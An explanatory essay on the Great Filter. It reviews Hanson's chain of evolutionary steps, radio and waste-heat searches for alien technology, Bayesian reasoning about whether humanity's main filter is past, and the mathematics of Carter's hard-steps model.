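# Evidence from the history of life on whether humanity's main filter is already past

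## The question and the ideas it rests on

The Great Filter is the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever combination of improbable steps keeps almost all planets from producing a civilisation that expands visibly through space. The idea starts from the observation that the universe we can see holds something like 10²² stars, many of them much older than the sun, but nobody has seen a sign that anyone has settled or rebuilt any of them. Writers on the subject call this absence of signs the Great Silence, or just the silence.

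Something must therefore stop nearly every planet somewhere between lifeless chemistry and large-scale expansion. The absence of signs of other civilizations is a warning if this barrier lies ahead of humanity, but little cause for concern if humanity has already passed it. Earth is the only planet known to have gone even part of the way, so the argument about humanity's future relies on fossils, old rocks and estimates of how long Earth's climate will stay habitable.

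### Fermi's question

The puzzle is usually named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who raised it over lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory, probably in the summer of 1950. *Where Is Everybody?* (Jones, 1985) collects letters from Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York, the three physicists who ate with him. All three remembered the question in much the same words. York also recalled that Fermi went through the probability of Earth-like planets, of life given such a planet, and of humans given life, along with the likely duration of high technology, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. York's memory of what Fermi said next was hazy, but he thought Fermi had suggested that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that technological civilisations might not last long enough to achieve it.

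Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, argues that Fermi doubted interstellar travel but never the existence of aliens. Michael Hart introduced the inference from "they are not here" to "they do not exist" in 1975, and Frank Tipler extended it to self-copying machines in 1980. Gray adds that the inference needs several unproven assumptions, including that travel between stars is feasible and that a settled galaxy would stay settled. A reply, *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), treats the history of the name as a separate question from how serious the problem is, which seems right.

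The problem is hard to dismiss because spreading across the galaxy could take far less time than some civilisations may have had. In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) estimates that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years. At a hundredth of light speed, they might need twenty million. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, so a civilisation there could have failed at this a thousand times and still have arrived before the first humans.

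### Hanson's chain of steps

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, turned the question into a list. It sets out a best guess at the path from dead matter to an expansion that nobody could miss, and Hanson did not mean it to be complete:

1. The right star system, including organic chemicals
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA, a chemical relative of DNA
3. Simple single cells, such as bacteria
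4. Complex single cells, the kind that animals and plants are built from
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Life with many cells
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Where humanity is now
9. A colonisation explosion

The chance that lifeless matter eventually produces a civilization that spreads through space is the product of the chances of each step. Biologists have offered plausible accounts of how the earlier steps happened, and technological optimists have a plausible account of the last one. Together, these accounts predict many visible civilizations, but we have seen none. Hanson concluded that at least one of the accounts must be wrong, and that humanity's prospects depend on which.

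The filter can be large even if no single step is extremely improbable. Hanson tentatively counted eleven hurdles, made up of about nine slow biological steps, getting the right planet around the right star, and humanity not destroying itself soon. If each cuts the odds by a factor of one hundred, the whole chain succeeds about once in 10²² tries. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, point out that this is roughly one success among all the stars in the observable universe. Popular accounts often reduce the filter to one dramatic barrier. Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, objects that the claim was always that a set of steps adds up to a large filter. If stranger forms of life could reach the stars by other routes, there would be more chances of a visible expansion, so the filter along the human route would have to be stricter still.

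### Early filter, late filter

The eighth item on the list is humanity's present stage. The part of the Great Filter before it is the early filter, and the part after it is the late filter. A late filter could be a catastrophe that destroys almost every civilisation soon after it reaches this stage. It could also be milder. If travel between stars turned out to be impossible in practice, humanity might survive very well but never leave the solar system.

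Both parts of the filter can be large at once, but for a given total, the larger one is, the smaller the other must be. The past pass probability, *a*, is the chance that a suitable planet reaches a stage like humanity's. The future pass probability, *b*, is the chance that a civilisation at that stage goes on to expand visibly. Suppose, with figures invented for the arithmetic, that one suitable planet in a trillion produces a visible expansion. If only one in half a trillion reaches humanity's stage, then half of those go on to expand, and the outlook is decent. If one in a thousand reaches that stage, only one in a billion of those goes on to expand.

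This is why discovering life elsewhere can be bad news for humanity's future. Bostrom hoped that probes would find Mars sterile: "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit." If life had begun independently on two planets around one star, it must have begun on many planets elsewhere, and the origin of life could no longer account for much of the filter. A fossil of something like a trilobite would be worse news than a microbe, and a vertebrate worse still, because each would leave fewer past steps that could account for much of the filter.

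This example has become less hypothetical. Gohd (2026), in *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?*, reported that the Perseverance rover detected organic material hundreds of times in two mudstones, the most robust such result in Jezero crater. Organic molecules contain carbon, but they don't have to come from living things. Ordinary chemistry could have made these, and according to Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*, only samples brought back to Earth can settle whether life did.

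Even a confirmed Martian microbe would leave much uncertain about where the filter lies. Rocks might have carried life from one planet to the other, in which case, as Hanson notes, nobody would know much more than before. A microbe that arose independently would rule out only the first few steps on the list. Complex cells, animals and tool use would remain candidates, so how much the discovery shocked someone would depend on how much of the filter they had placed at the origin of life.

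### Dice, locks and kinds of step

The steps on the list may differ in how chance enters into them, and the differences affect what anyone can learn from dates.

A hard step is a necessary event with a roughly constant chance per unit of time and an expected wait much longer than the time available. Someone who throws ten dice once a minute, hoping for ten sixes within the hour, faces a hard step because the average wait is about 115 years. An easy step is the same, except that the expected wait is short compared with the time available. If the person throws one die instead and needs a single six, the average wait is six minutes.

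A delay step takes a roughly fixed time, and luck plays almost no part in it. The build-up of oxygen in Earth's air may have been one. A try-once step has only one chance to go well. An example is whether a planet forms at a suitable distance from a suitable star.

Researchers also use other labels. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses "try-try" for any step that allows repeated attempts, hard or easy. Hanson's 2025 essay adds "enable" steps, where some outside condition has to change before life can advance.

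Whether an evolutionary step is hard depends on how much time is available as well as how likely the step is at any moment. If you throw three dice once a minute, three sixes will take 216 minutes on average, so getting them is hard in ten minutes but easy over a long weekend. Similarly, an evolutionary change that is hard on a planet with a billion habitable years could be easy on a planet with a trillion.

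Hanson's 1998 essay describes someone who has one hour to open five combination locks in order, by trial and error, when the expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The hour almost always runs out before all five are open. In the rare cases where they all open in time, the two easiest take about their expected times, but the ten-hour and hundred-hour locks each take about 0.24 hours on average, with about 0.24 hours left over at the end. So the time spent on a hard lock in these cases is almost no guide to how hard the lock was. This is a problem for attempts to infer the difficulty of evolutionary steps directly from their timing in the fossil record.

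Cancer follows the same pattern, and Hanson and colleagues trace the standard model of it to 1953. A human cell typically needs six or seven mutations to turn cancerous, each with an expected wait far longer than a lifetime, so almost no cell acquires them all. Yet a body has about 3 × 10¹³ cells, and about 40 per cent of people develop cancer. In the same way, a universe with enough planets could produce a few civilisations, however low the odds on each planet.

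It is still unknown whether Earth's history contained any hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that it contained none, and that the main innovations could occur only once the planet's surface had become fit for them.

### Why Earth is a biased sample

Life and intelligence arose on Earth, the one planet that anyone has studied closely, but this does not show that they arise on most planets like it. Observers will always find that life and intelligence arose on the planet where they evolved, however rare such planets are. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

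Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* begins with a simpler bias, using an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a hundred fish in a pond, and every one is longer than six inches. If the net cannot hold smaller fish, the catch is no evidence that the pond has none. The need for an observer limits our sample of planets in the same way. Whether intelligent life arises on a large share of suitable planets or on one in a million billion, every intelligent creature will trace its origin to a planet where it did arise. Even if humans could question every intelligent species in the cosmos by telepathy, all of them would report that intelligence had evolved on their planet, and their answers would be no evidence of how many planets had failed to produce it.

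Human existence would count against the hypothesis that intelligent life is so improbable that it should not have appeared anywhere in the universe. Some philosophers also hold that the fact to explain is that life arose on *this* planet in particular, which would favour the view that life arises easily. There is no agreed rule for reasoning from one's own existence, and the choice of rule can change the answer to whether humanity's main filter is past.

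An independent origin of life on Mars would be far better evidence about how easily life starts than its origin on Earth, because humans did not need life to begin on Mars in order to exist.

### Earth's calendar

Below, Ga means billions of years ago and Gyr means a billion years. The dates for water, life, oxygen and complex cells come from Wilman and colleagues, except the date for the oldest confirmed microfossils, which comes from Bostrom. The limit for animals and the range for the end of habitability come from Mills and colleagues. Specialists dispute several of these dates, some by hundreds of millions of years.

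| Event | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Earth forms | 4.5 Ga |
| Liquid water at the surface | before 4 Ga |
| First life | before 3.8 Ga; oldest confirmed microfossils 3.5 Ga |
| Oxygen accumulates in the air | 2.4 Ga, but near modern levels only from about 0.4 Ga |
| Complex cells | earliest fossils 1.78 Ga |
| Animals | before 0.54 Ga |
| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 years ago |
| Earth becomes uninhabitable, at least for land plants | 1.0 to 1.9 Gyr from now |

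The habitable window, *L*, in the last row is the total time in which a planet can support the life in question. When the physicist Brandon Carter first reasoned about these timings in 1983, he assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the sun burned steadily, about another five billion years, which put humans near the middle of the window. In later models, plants run short of carbon dioxide or the planet overheats much sooner, so humans arrived some 70 to 80 per cent of the way through. A late arrival is roughly what one would expect if a species had to evolve through several hard steps, though slow changes in the planet could also produce it.

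### The two questions

How much we should worry about the future, given that we see no signs of alien civilizations, depends on how much of the Great Filter could plausibly be in our past. The history of life is the place to look for evidence of this.

Whether the main filter is past may depend on how long planets stay habitable. In the model that Hanson and colleagues use, with six hard steps, doubling that time multiplies the chance of completing them all by 64. If planets elsewhere commonly have far more time than Earth, life there may get through steps that look prohibitive here. More of the filter would then have to lie in the future to explain the same absence of visible civilizations. Small, dim stars far outlast the sun, but nobody yet knows whether complex life can live on their planets.

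## What the silence shows and how it divides between past and future

The word "silence" covers two observations. Radio astronomers have listened for signals from other stars and have not confirmed one, and nobody has seen a planet, star or galaxy that looks as if someone has rebuilt it. Mills and colleagues similarly distinguish the absence of visitors to Earth from the failure to find technology elsewhere, and note that writers often confuse the two.

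The lack of signals is weak evidence for a Great Filter because astronomers have checked so few of the places where a signal could be. The lack of any visible expansion is much stronger evidence, although it too has gaps.

### How much radio astronomers have searched

The largest search so far is Breakthrough Listen, which began in July 2015 with $100 million to spend over ten years. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) reports that the project's first surveys covered 692 nearby stars and then 1,327. Since mid-2022 the project has also searched data that MeerKAT, an array of 64 radio dishes in South Africa, collects during other astronomers' observations. This has produced about 1.2 million usable pointings and adds about 29,000 newly observed stars each month. To check that the system would notice an alien transmitter, the team had it find the radio signal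 from the James Webb Space Telescope.

The project's most exciting signal seemed to come from Proxima Centauri, the sun's nearest neighbour. It passed every test the team then had for ruling out interference. The team later looked more closely, found signals of the same shape in data taken while the telescope pointed elsewhere, and concluded that the source was human.

Even a million pointings leave most possible signals unexamined, because each one covers only some frequencies, for a few minutes, and only signals above a certain strength. *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) measures the progress of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) against a "cosmic haystack" with eight dimensions: three for position in space, and one each for a signal's strength, frequency, bandwidth, polarisation and rate of repetition. The haystack extends about as far as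 the centre of the galaxy, and the radio searches included in the estimate had covered about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of it. If the haystack were Earth's oceans, astronomers would have examined about 8,000 litres, roughly the volume of a large hot tub.

In an earlier and better-known estimate from 2010, the astronomer Jill Tarter and colleagues compared the search so far to a glass of seawater. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) gives the range behind that comparison as 0.07 millilitres to 2,100 litres, depending on whether a transmitter lasts a hundred years or three billion.

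Wright and colleagues make these fractions more concrete by imagining space full of one-megawatt beacons, all broadcasting steadily in every direction. The 692-star survey could have detected such a beacon only within about nine light years. Even if the beacons were less than a light year apart, the survey would probably have missed them all.

The haystack is a rough measure. Houston and colleagues (2021), in *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI*, object that it counts every part of the search space equally, including parts where a signal may have almost no chance of being found, and that it gives heavy weight to high frequencies. It also predates the MeerKAT survey. But even if searchers had covered a million times as much since 2018, they would still have examined less than one part in a hundred billion of the search space. Wright and colleagues are right that we can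 learn almost nothing from failed radio searches alone about how many civilisations there are.

### Why an expansion would be easier to see

Hanson's argument for a filter rests on the absence of visible colonisation, not on radio searches. Astronomers can pick up a message only if they look at the right star, at the right frequency, while someone is transmitting. An expansion that reached most stars and used most of what it found there would be visible in every direction, even to astronomers who were not looking for it. Wilman and colleagues answer critics who say the search has barely begun by arguing that the last step on Hanson's list is a colonisation explosion, which astronomers would have noticed by now.

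Hanson gives two reasons to expect expansion to be common and conspicuous. First, it takes only a few colonists. Even if most members of a civilisation would rather stay at home, the few who leave will have descendants, who will tend to come from people who like to leave. Second, settlers change the places where they live. They might turn asteroids into solar collectors or take whole planets apart for material. But Jupiter and the asteroid belt are still here, and ordinary physics explains the stars and galaxies beyond them well.

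Hanson thinks alien civilisations could plausibly have set aside a few places, perhaps including our neighbourhood, as nature reserves, but he finds it implausible that they did so with nearly everything astronomers can see. Many separate powers would have to agree on the policy and stop every intruder and every stray radio broadcast.

Wright and colleagues also object that Hart's inference from the absence of aliens on Earth assumes any visitors would have settled here for good. Humans can fly almost anywhere on Earth within days, yet most places show no obvious trace of them. Alien machines might be in the solar system now without our knowing, because hardly anyone has looked. This is a good reply to Hart, but it weakens Hanson's argument less, because settlers who enclosed stars or dismantled planets would be visible from far away, whether or not they ever came here.

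### Looking for waste heat

Some astronomers have looked for this kind of construction directly. Any civilization that uses a lot of energy has to get rid of a lot of heat. A swarm of solar collectors around a star, called a Dyson sphere after the physicist Freeman Dyson, would absorb some of the star's visible light and give off that energy as infrared. A galaxy full of such swarms would look dimmer than expected in visible light and brighter in infrared, but dust has much the same effect.

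The early surveys could therefore rule out only extreme cases. Griffith and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, looked at about 100,000 galaxies in data from the WISE infrared satellite. They found none in which aliens could be using more than 85 per cent of the starlight. Wright and colleagues considered this a weak limit, since few civilisations would come near it. A "Type III" society uses the energy of a whole galaxy. Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, looked for galaxies that someone had wrapped completely in a cold, opaque screen, and concluded that there was "not one in millions of galaxies".

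Two studies from 2026 reach much lower levels of waste heat. Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, calculated the most waste heat that each of about 20,000 nearby galaxies could be emitting if all its mid-infrared light were artificial. For a typical galaxy, this limit was under 3 per cent of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. But they left out every galaxy whose infrared colours suggested a burst of star formation or a feeding black hole, and aliens with a large energy supply could produce similar colours.

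Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, studied only 129 galaxies, but in more detail, and included ones that are hard to interpret. They measured each galaxy in 24 bands, from ultraviolet to infrared, and fitted stars, dust, black hole and Dyson spheres together. This helps because Dyson spheres must dim the starlight they turn into heat but, unlike dust, need not redden the light from a galaxy's gas. When they tested the method by adding simulated swarms of Dyson spheres to the data, they could detect swarms that caught as little as 4 to 5 per cent of the light in galaxies that had stopped forming stars.

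Curtis and colleagues could explain all 129 galaxies without a swarm. They conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms catching a quarter of their starlight. The sample is too small to rule out swarms on that scale in one galaxy in forty. They hope to extend the search to about ten million galaxies.

A Swedish-led project called Hephaistos searched about five million stars in the Milky Way and picked out seven small red stars with excess infrared light. The James Webb Space Telescope observed two of them in 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report in *Project Hephaistos* that each has a dusty galaxy far behind it and almost exactly in line with it, and that the WISE telescope had blurred the star and galaxy together. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) reports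 older images and radio data for nine candidates. Two had clear contamination, three had weaker signs of it, and four looked clean. The two that Webb observed were among those four, so the other two may also be contaminated.

The evidence is therefore strongest against the kind of expansion Hanson had in mind, in which settlers use nearly everything they can reach. It is weaker against civilisations that spread widely but use a few per cent of the available starlight, and against those that would leave a galaxy looking natural.

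### How small the chances must be

Let *N* be the number of suitable planets from which an expansion would be visible to us by now. If *a* is the probability that such a planet passes the steps already behind us, and *b* is the probability that it then passes the steps still ahead, the expected number of visible expansions is *N* × *a* × *b*. If planets succeed or fail independently, the chance of seeing no expansion is about e^(−*Nab*).

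This chance is 37 per cent when *Nab* is 1, 5 per cent when it is 3, and about one in 22,000 when it is 10. Silence is likely only if *Nab* is not much above one. Hanson reaches the same limit in a technical appendix by adding up all the places and times from which an expansion could have reached us.

The size of *N* depends on which observations one trusts. The Milky Way has roughly 300 billion stars, so accepting the silence only for our own galaxy requires a filter that stops all but about one of them. Accepting it for the whole visible universe requires a filter that stops all but one star in 10²², which is more than ten orders of magnitude stricter. Doubts about distant galaxies can therefore make the required filter much weaker, but they don't remove the need for one.

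Hanson's eleven factors of one hundred show how the product can divide between past and future:

- One star in a hundred has a suitable planet, so 10²² stars give *N* = 10²⁰.
- Nine biological steps each have an expected wait of about 30 billion years, against roughly 0.3 billion available. Each therefore has about a 1 per cent chance, which makes *a* = 0.01⁹ = 10⁻¹⁸.
- A civilisation like ours has a 1 per cent chance of neither destroying itself soon nor permanently banning colonisation, so *b* = 0.01.

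Together, the eleven factors give Hanson's total of 0.01¹¹ = 10⁻²².

In this example, the early filter accounts for twenty of the twenty-two orders of magnitude, yet humanity still has a 99 per cent chance of failure. About a hundred civilisations reach our stage, and ninety-nine of them get no further. But if one biological step were a hundred times less likely, *b* could be close to one and the sky would look the same. The silence limits only the product of *a* and *b*, so separating them requires other evidence.

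### How much the silence should add to our worries

How much worry the silence justifies depends on what someone believed beforehand. Call the future "closed" if *b* is so small that practically no civilisation at our stage ever expands visibly, and "open" if a reasonable share do. A closed future need not mean extinction. Let *q* be the probability someone gives a closed future before considering the silence.

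If the future is closed, there will be silence however easy the past steps were. If the future is open, there will be silence only if the past steps are improbable enough to explain it alone. Let *p* be the probability that they are. The total probability of silence is then *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*, and the part of it that comes from closed futures is *q*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a closed future after the silence is

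*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*)

In a thousand imaginary universes with *q* at 1 per cent and *p* at 0.5, ten are closed, and all ten are silent. Of the 990 open ones, half, or 495, are silent. So 10 of the 505 silent universes are closed, or about 2 per cent. If *p* is only 0.01, about ten of the open universes are silent, and a silent universe is about as likely to be closed as open.

| Probability *p* that the past alone explains the silence | Closed future, starting from *q* = 1% | Closed future, starting from *q* = 10% |
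|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 9.2% | 53% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 92% |

The silence multiplies the odds of a closed future by 1/*p*. Someone who is fairly sure that the past steps were hard enough can learn almost nothing from it, but anyone who thinks that life and intelligence arise easily should take it as a serious warning. The fossil record is one of the few sources of evidence about *p*.

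The formula treats past and future as independent, so learning how hard the past steps were would not change our estimate of *b*. This could be wrong if, for example, the same kind of astronomical disaster tends to stop both microbes and civilisations. The formula also leaves out the fact that we exist. Some rules for reasoning from one's own existence assign a higher probability to universes with many civilisations like ours, and using these rules would lower *p*.

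### Ranges instead of best guesses

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), an influential paper on how surprised we should be by the silence, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord criticise how people use the Drake equation. The equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate of star formation to the lifetime of a civilisation. Most people who use it put in a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this amounts to claiming certainty about things nobody knows, and that this false certainty creates the paradox.

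They illustrate this with a toy example. Suppose that the chance of a civilisation arising at a star is the product of nine factors, and that each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the best guess for the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is around 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if one draws each factor at random from its range, and repeats this many times, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time. This is because several factors are sometimes small at once, a possibility that multiplying the best guesses leaves out.

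Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with the real equation. First they mixed and matched other researchers' published estimates. Most of the combinations were optimistic, but together they implied a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

Next they used their own ranges. For most factors they chose a log-uniform prior, which gives equal weight to each order of magnitude. For the origin of life they chose a much wider distribution, centred on one origin per habitable planet with a standard deviation of fifty orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how large a molecular accident life needed, and the expected wait could grow exponentially with the size of the accident. The mean number of civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. The chance of being alone was 52 per cent for the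 galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe.

They then took the silence into account. Finding nobody around a thousand nearby stars raised the 52 per cent to 53. The absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy raised it to 99.6, and raised the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 38 to 85 per cent. So in their model too, the lack of expansion matters much more than the failed signal searches.

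In the settlement case, accounting for the silence lowered the median chance that life starts on a habitable planet by a factor of about 10³⁷, but left the median lifetime of a civilisation at about a million years. When a product turns out smaller than expected, the estimate of its most uncertain factor usually falls the most, because that factor had the most room to be small. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence mainly shows that life is rare and gives no good reason for pessimism about human survival.

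This conclusion depends on the ranges assumed for the inputs. The share of intelligent species that become detectable ranges only from 0.01 to 1, and the lifetime of a civilisation from 100 to ten billion years. These ranges give no weight to a future in which, say, one civilisation in a trillion gets through the filter. This amounts to setting *q* close to zero in the update formula, and if *q* is exactly zero, no amount of silence can raise it. The paper acknowledges that the answer could change if the detectable share were radically uncertain, or if our uncertainty about the past steps covered fewer than seven orders of magnitude.

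Their work still helps in choosing *p*. If we take their 38 per cent as a rough estimate of the chance that the past alone explains a silent universe, a *q* of 1 per cent rises only to about 2.6 per cent. The estimate is rough because their figure also depends on how long civilisations last. Someone who thinks chemistry makes it fairly easy for life to start would choose a much smaller *p*.

They also allow for the possibility that astronomers are systematically failing to recognise what they see. If *s* is the chance that we would overlook even a large expansion, *p* in the update formula becomes *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*. An *s* of 10 per cent hardly affects the result when *p* is 0.5, but when *p* is 0.01, the same *s* cuts the probability of a closed future from 50 per cent to about 8.5 per cent. The most alarming numbers in the table are therefore justified only if we are very confident that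 we would recognise an expansion if we saw one.

### A simulation of missed signals

Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, also replace single guesses with ranges and conclude that there may be no paradox, but they are asking about radio contact. In their simulation, a planet moves at random, forward or back, between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which it can send and receive interstellar signals. Contact occurs if a signal from any planet within 500 light years reaches Earth during the 65 years in which humans have been able to notice one. By their figures, that region holds about two million stars, a tiny part of the galaxy.

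They ran the model with 100,000 random combinations of settings for each of several assumptions about how common habitable planets are. If 60 per cent of stars have one, the median probability of contact is below 0.42. If life also tends to take about as long to reach the Space Age as it did on Earth, the median is below 0.06, and hearing nothing would be the normal result.

The probability of contact varies widely from case to case. It is about 23 per cent in an example with timings like Earth's and a Space Age of a thousand years. When Spahn and Teufl cut the chance that intelligent and Space Age life falls back to the primitive stage from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, their upper limit on the probability of contact rises to 100 per cent.

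Their result supports Wright and colleagues' view that several decades of hearing nothing from nearby stars is not much of a mystery. It does not explain the absence of expansion, because civilisations in the model never spread beyond where they arose. The model therefore excludes a civilisation that arose a billion years ago on the far side of the galaxy and has since settled every star.

The model also gives no evidence against a late filter. Spahn and Teufl assume that the average Space Age lasts between 10 and 10,000 years, so every version of their galaxy has civilisations that soon lose the ability to communicate. The versions in which contact is unlikely tend to be those in which civilisations lose that ability soonest.

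## How the hard-steps model works

The silence is less worrying if the steps behind us were improbable enough to explain it on their own. Brandon Carter made the best-known argument that they were improbable. His argument starts by comparing two lengths of time and does not use the silence as evidence.

### Carter's coincidence

*The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter 1983) estimates that evolution on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a civilisation, and that the sun burns hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years. These times differ by a factor of only two or three. Since their causes are unrelated, one might have expected them to differ by many orders of magnitude. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, and stars last a long time because gravity is weak.

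Carter asked how long a planet like Earth would take, on average, to produce a scientific civilisation if it could stay habitable for ever. He compared three possible answers with the lifetime of the sun.

If the average time were much shorter than the sun's lifetime, we should have appeared when the sun was young. For example, if the whole process amounted to one random event with an average wait of 100 million years, the chance that it still hadn't happened after 4 billion years would be e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Carter rejected this case because he could think of no particular reason why our arrival should have been so delayed.

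The average time might instead be about the same as the sun's lifetime. This would fit the dates well, but two unrelated processes would have to take about the same time by coincidence. If the average time is equally likely to fall in any of twenty orders of magnitude, the chance that it falls in the same one as the sun's lifetime is 5 per cent. Carter set this case aside, to be reconsidered only if there was strong evidence against both of the others.

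That leaves an average time much longer than the sun's lifetime. Nearly every planet then becomes uninhabitable before a civilisation appears, so observers exist only on the exceptional planets where evolution went much faster than usual. Finishing within 8 billion years takes less luck than finishing within one billion, so few of these planets will produce observers very early. We should therefore expect evolution to have used up a fair part of the sun's lifetime, as it did. This explanation requires civilisations to be extremely rare and the universe to be large enough to contain some anyway.

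When Carter presented the paper, the astronomer W. H. McCrea objected that evolution seemed to need to know in advance that a catastrophe was coming. Carter replied that the end of habitability had no influence on our past. It only prevents advanced life from arising where it would have taken longer to evolve. Without such deadlines, advanced life would eventually become far more common, but most of it would arise much later than we did.

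The dismissal of the first case is the weakest part of the argument. That dismissal assumes that nothing about Earth's environment delayed evolution, but Mills and colleagues propose that the environment did.

### Why time enters as a power

Carter also concluded that natural selection can work quickly. In a large population, a genetic change that gives an advantage of about 1 per cent can spread within a few thousand generations. If strong selection had pushed steadily towards humans from the start, they would have evolved tens of thousands of times faster than they did. But selection favours whatever helps at the moment, in local conditions that keep changing. Carter therefore treated each major advance on the way to a civilisation as a chance event with a fixed probability per unit of time.

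If this probability is λ, the average wait for the step is 1/λ. Carter thought eyes have a short average wait, because even a crude light detector is useful almost anywhere. Wings probably take much longer, because a half-formed wing is usually a burden. But a civilisation does not need wings. The steps that matter are both necessary for a civilisation and slow compared with the habitable window, *L*.

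The chance that a single step has happened by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). For a hard step, λ*t* is small, so the chance is very nearly λ*t*. A step with an average wait of 100 billion years has about a 1 per cent chance of happening in one billion years and a 2 per cent chance in two billion.

With two steps, the chance that both events fall within time *t* is about λ₁*t* × λ₂*t*. In half of those cases they would come in the wrong order, so the chance of completing the sequence is λ₁λ₂*t*²/2. With *n* steps, only one of the *n*! possible orders is right, and the chance becomes

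λ₁λ₂…λₙ *tⁿ* / *n*!

Carter's 1983 version ignored the order of the steps, which removes the *n*! but leaves the power of *t* unchanged. The standard model of cancer uses the same mathematics. *Star Masses and Star-Planet Distances for Earth-like Habitability* (Waltham, 2017) reports that the cancer model has passed tests against statistics on real cases. This supports the mathematics, but not the claim that evolution had hard steps.

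Now consider only the planets that finish within the window. The share of them that had already finished by time *t* is the chance of finishing by *t* divided by the chance of finishing by *L*. All the λs cancel, leaving

(*t*/*L*)*ⁿ*

With four hard steps, only one successful planet in sixteen finishes in the first half of its window.

### When each step should fall

A similar argument gives the timing of the earlier steps. A step whose average wait is far longer than the window is about equally likely to happen at any moment within the window. On a successful planet, the dates of *n* hard steps therefore behave like *n* points picked at random on a line of length *L* and numbered from left to right.

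The darts cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces, and no piece has any reason to be longer on average than the others. Each therefore averages *L*/(*n* + 1). This gives three results:

- The *r*-th hard step happens, on average, at *rL*/(*n* + 1).
- The average gap between one hard step and the next is *L*/(*n* + 1).
- The average time left after the last step is also *L*/(*n* + 1).

*On the Origin and Evolution of Life in the Galaxy* (McCabe and Lucas, 2010) calculates the average dates for a window of 5 billion years. The table gives these dates in billions of years after the window opens, and adds the time left over.

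| Hard steps | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | | | | | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | | | | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 | | | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 0.8 |

Individual planets can stray a long way from these averages. For the *r*-th step to fall at time *t*, *r* − 1 darts must land before *t*, one must land at *t*, and the other *n* − *r* must land after it. Counting the ways this can happen gives the full probability density:

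*n*! *t*^(*r*−1) (*L* − *t*)^(*n*−*r*) / ((*r* − 1)! (*n* − *r*)! *Lⁿ*)

In the preprint of Carter (2007), *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, this formula mistakenly has (*t* − *L*) instead of (*L* − *t*), which would make the probability negative whenever *n* − *r* is odd. Waltham prints it correctly.

With four hard steps in a window of 5 billion years, the last one comes after 4 billion years on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 billion. The gaps between steps average a billion years with the same standard deviation, and any given gap has nearly a one in five chance of being shorter than 250 million years. So the model does not require evenly spaced steps on any particular planet, and a somewhat uneven record is weak evidence against it.

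### Two steps of very different difficulty

Suppose intelligent life needs two hard steps. The first has an expected wait of 50 billion years and the second 5,000 billion, and the window is 5 billion years long. By the approximate formula, the chance of success is (5/50) × (5/5,000) / 2, or 5 in 100,000.

Out of a million such planets, about 95,000 complete the first step in time, and only about 48 complete both. On those 48, the first step takes 1.64 billion years on average and the second takes 1.68 billion, which leaves 1.68 billion years. A geologist on one of these planets could not tell from the dates which step was harder, even though one is a hundred times harder than the other.

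If the second step were a thousand times harder, about 48 planets in a billion would succeed instead of 48 in a million. As with Hanson's combination locks, the average times on the successful planets would hardly change.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. They calculated the probability of a particular set of dates, given that every step happened before the planet became uninhabitable. As the expected waits grow without limit, this probability approaches a positive constant. So in the model, no set of dates within the habitable period can rule out that a step was astronomically improbable.

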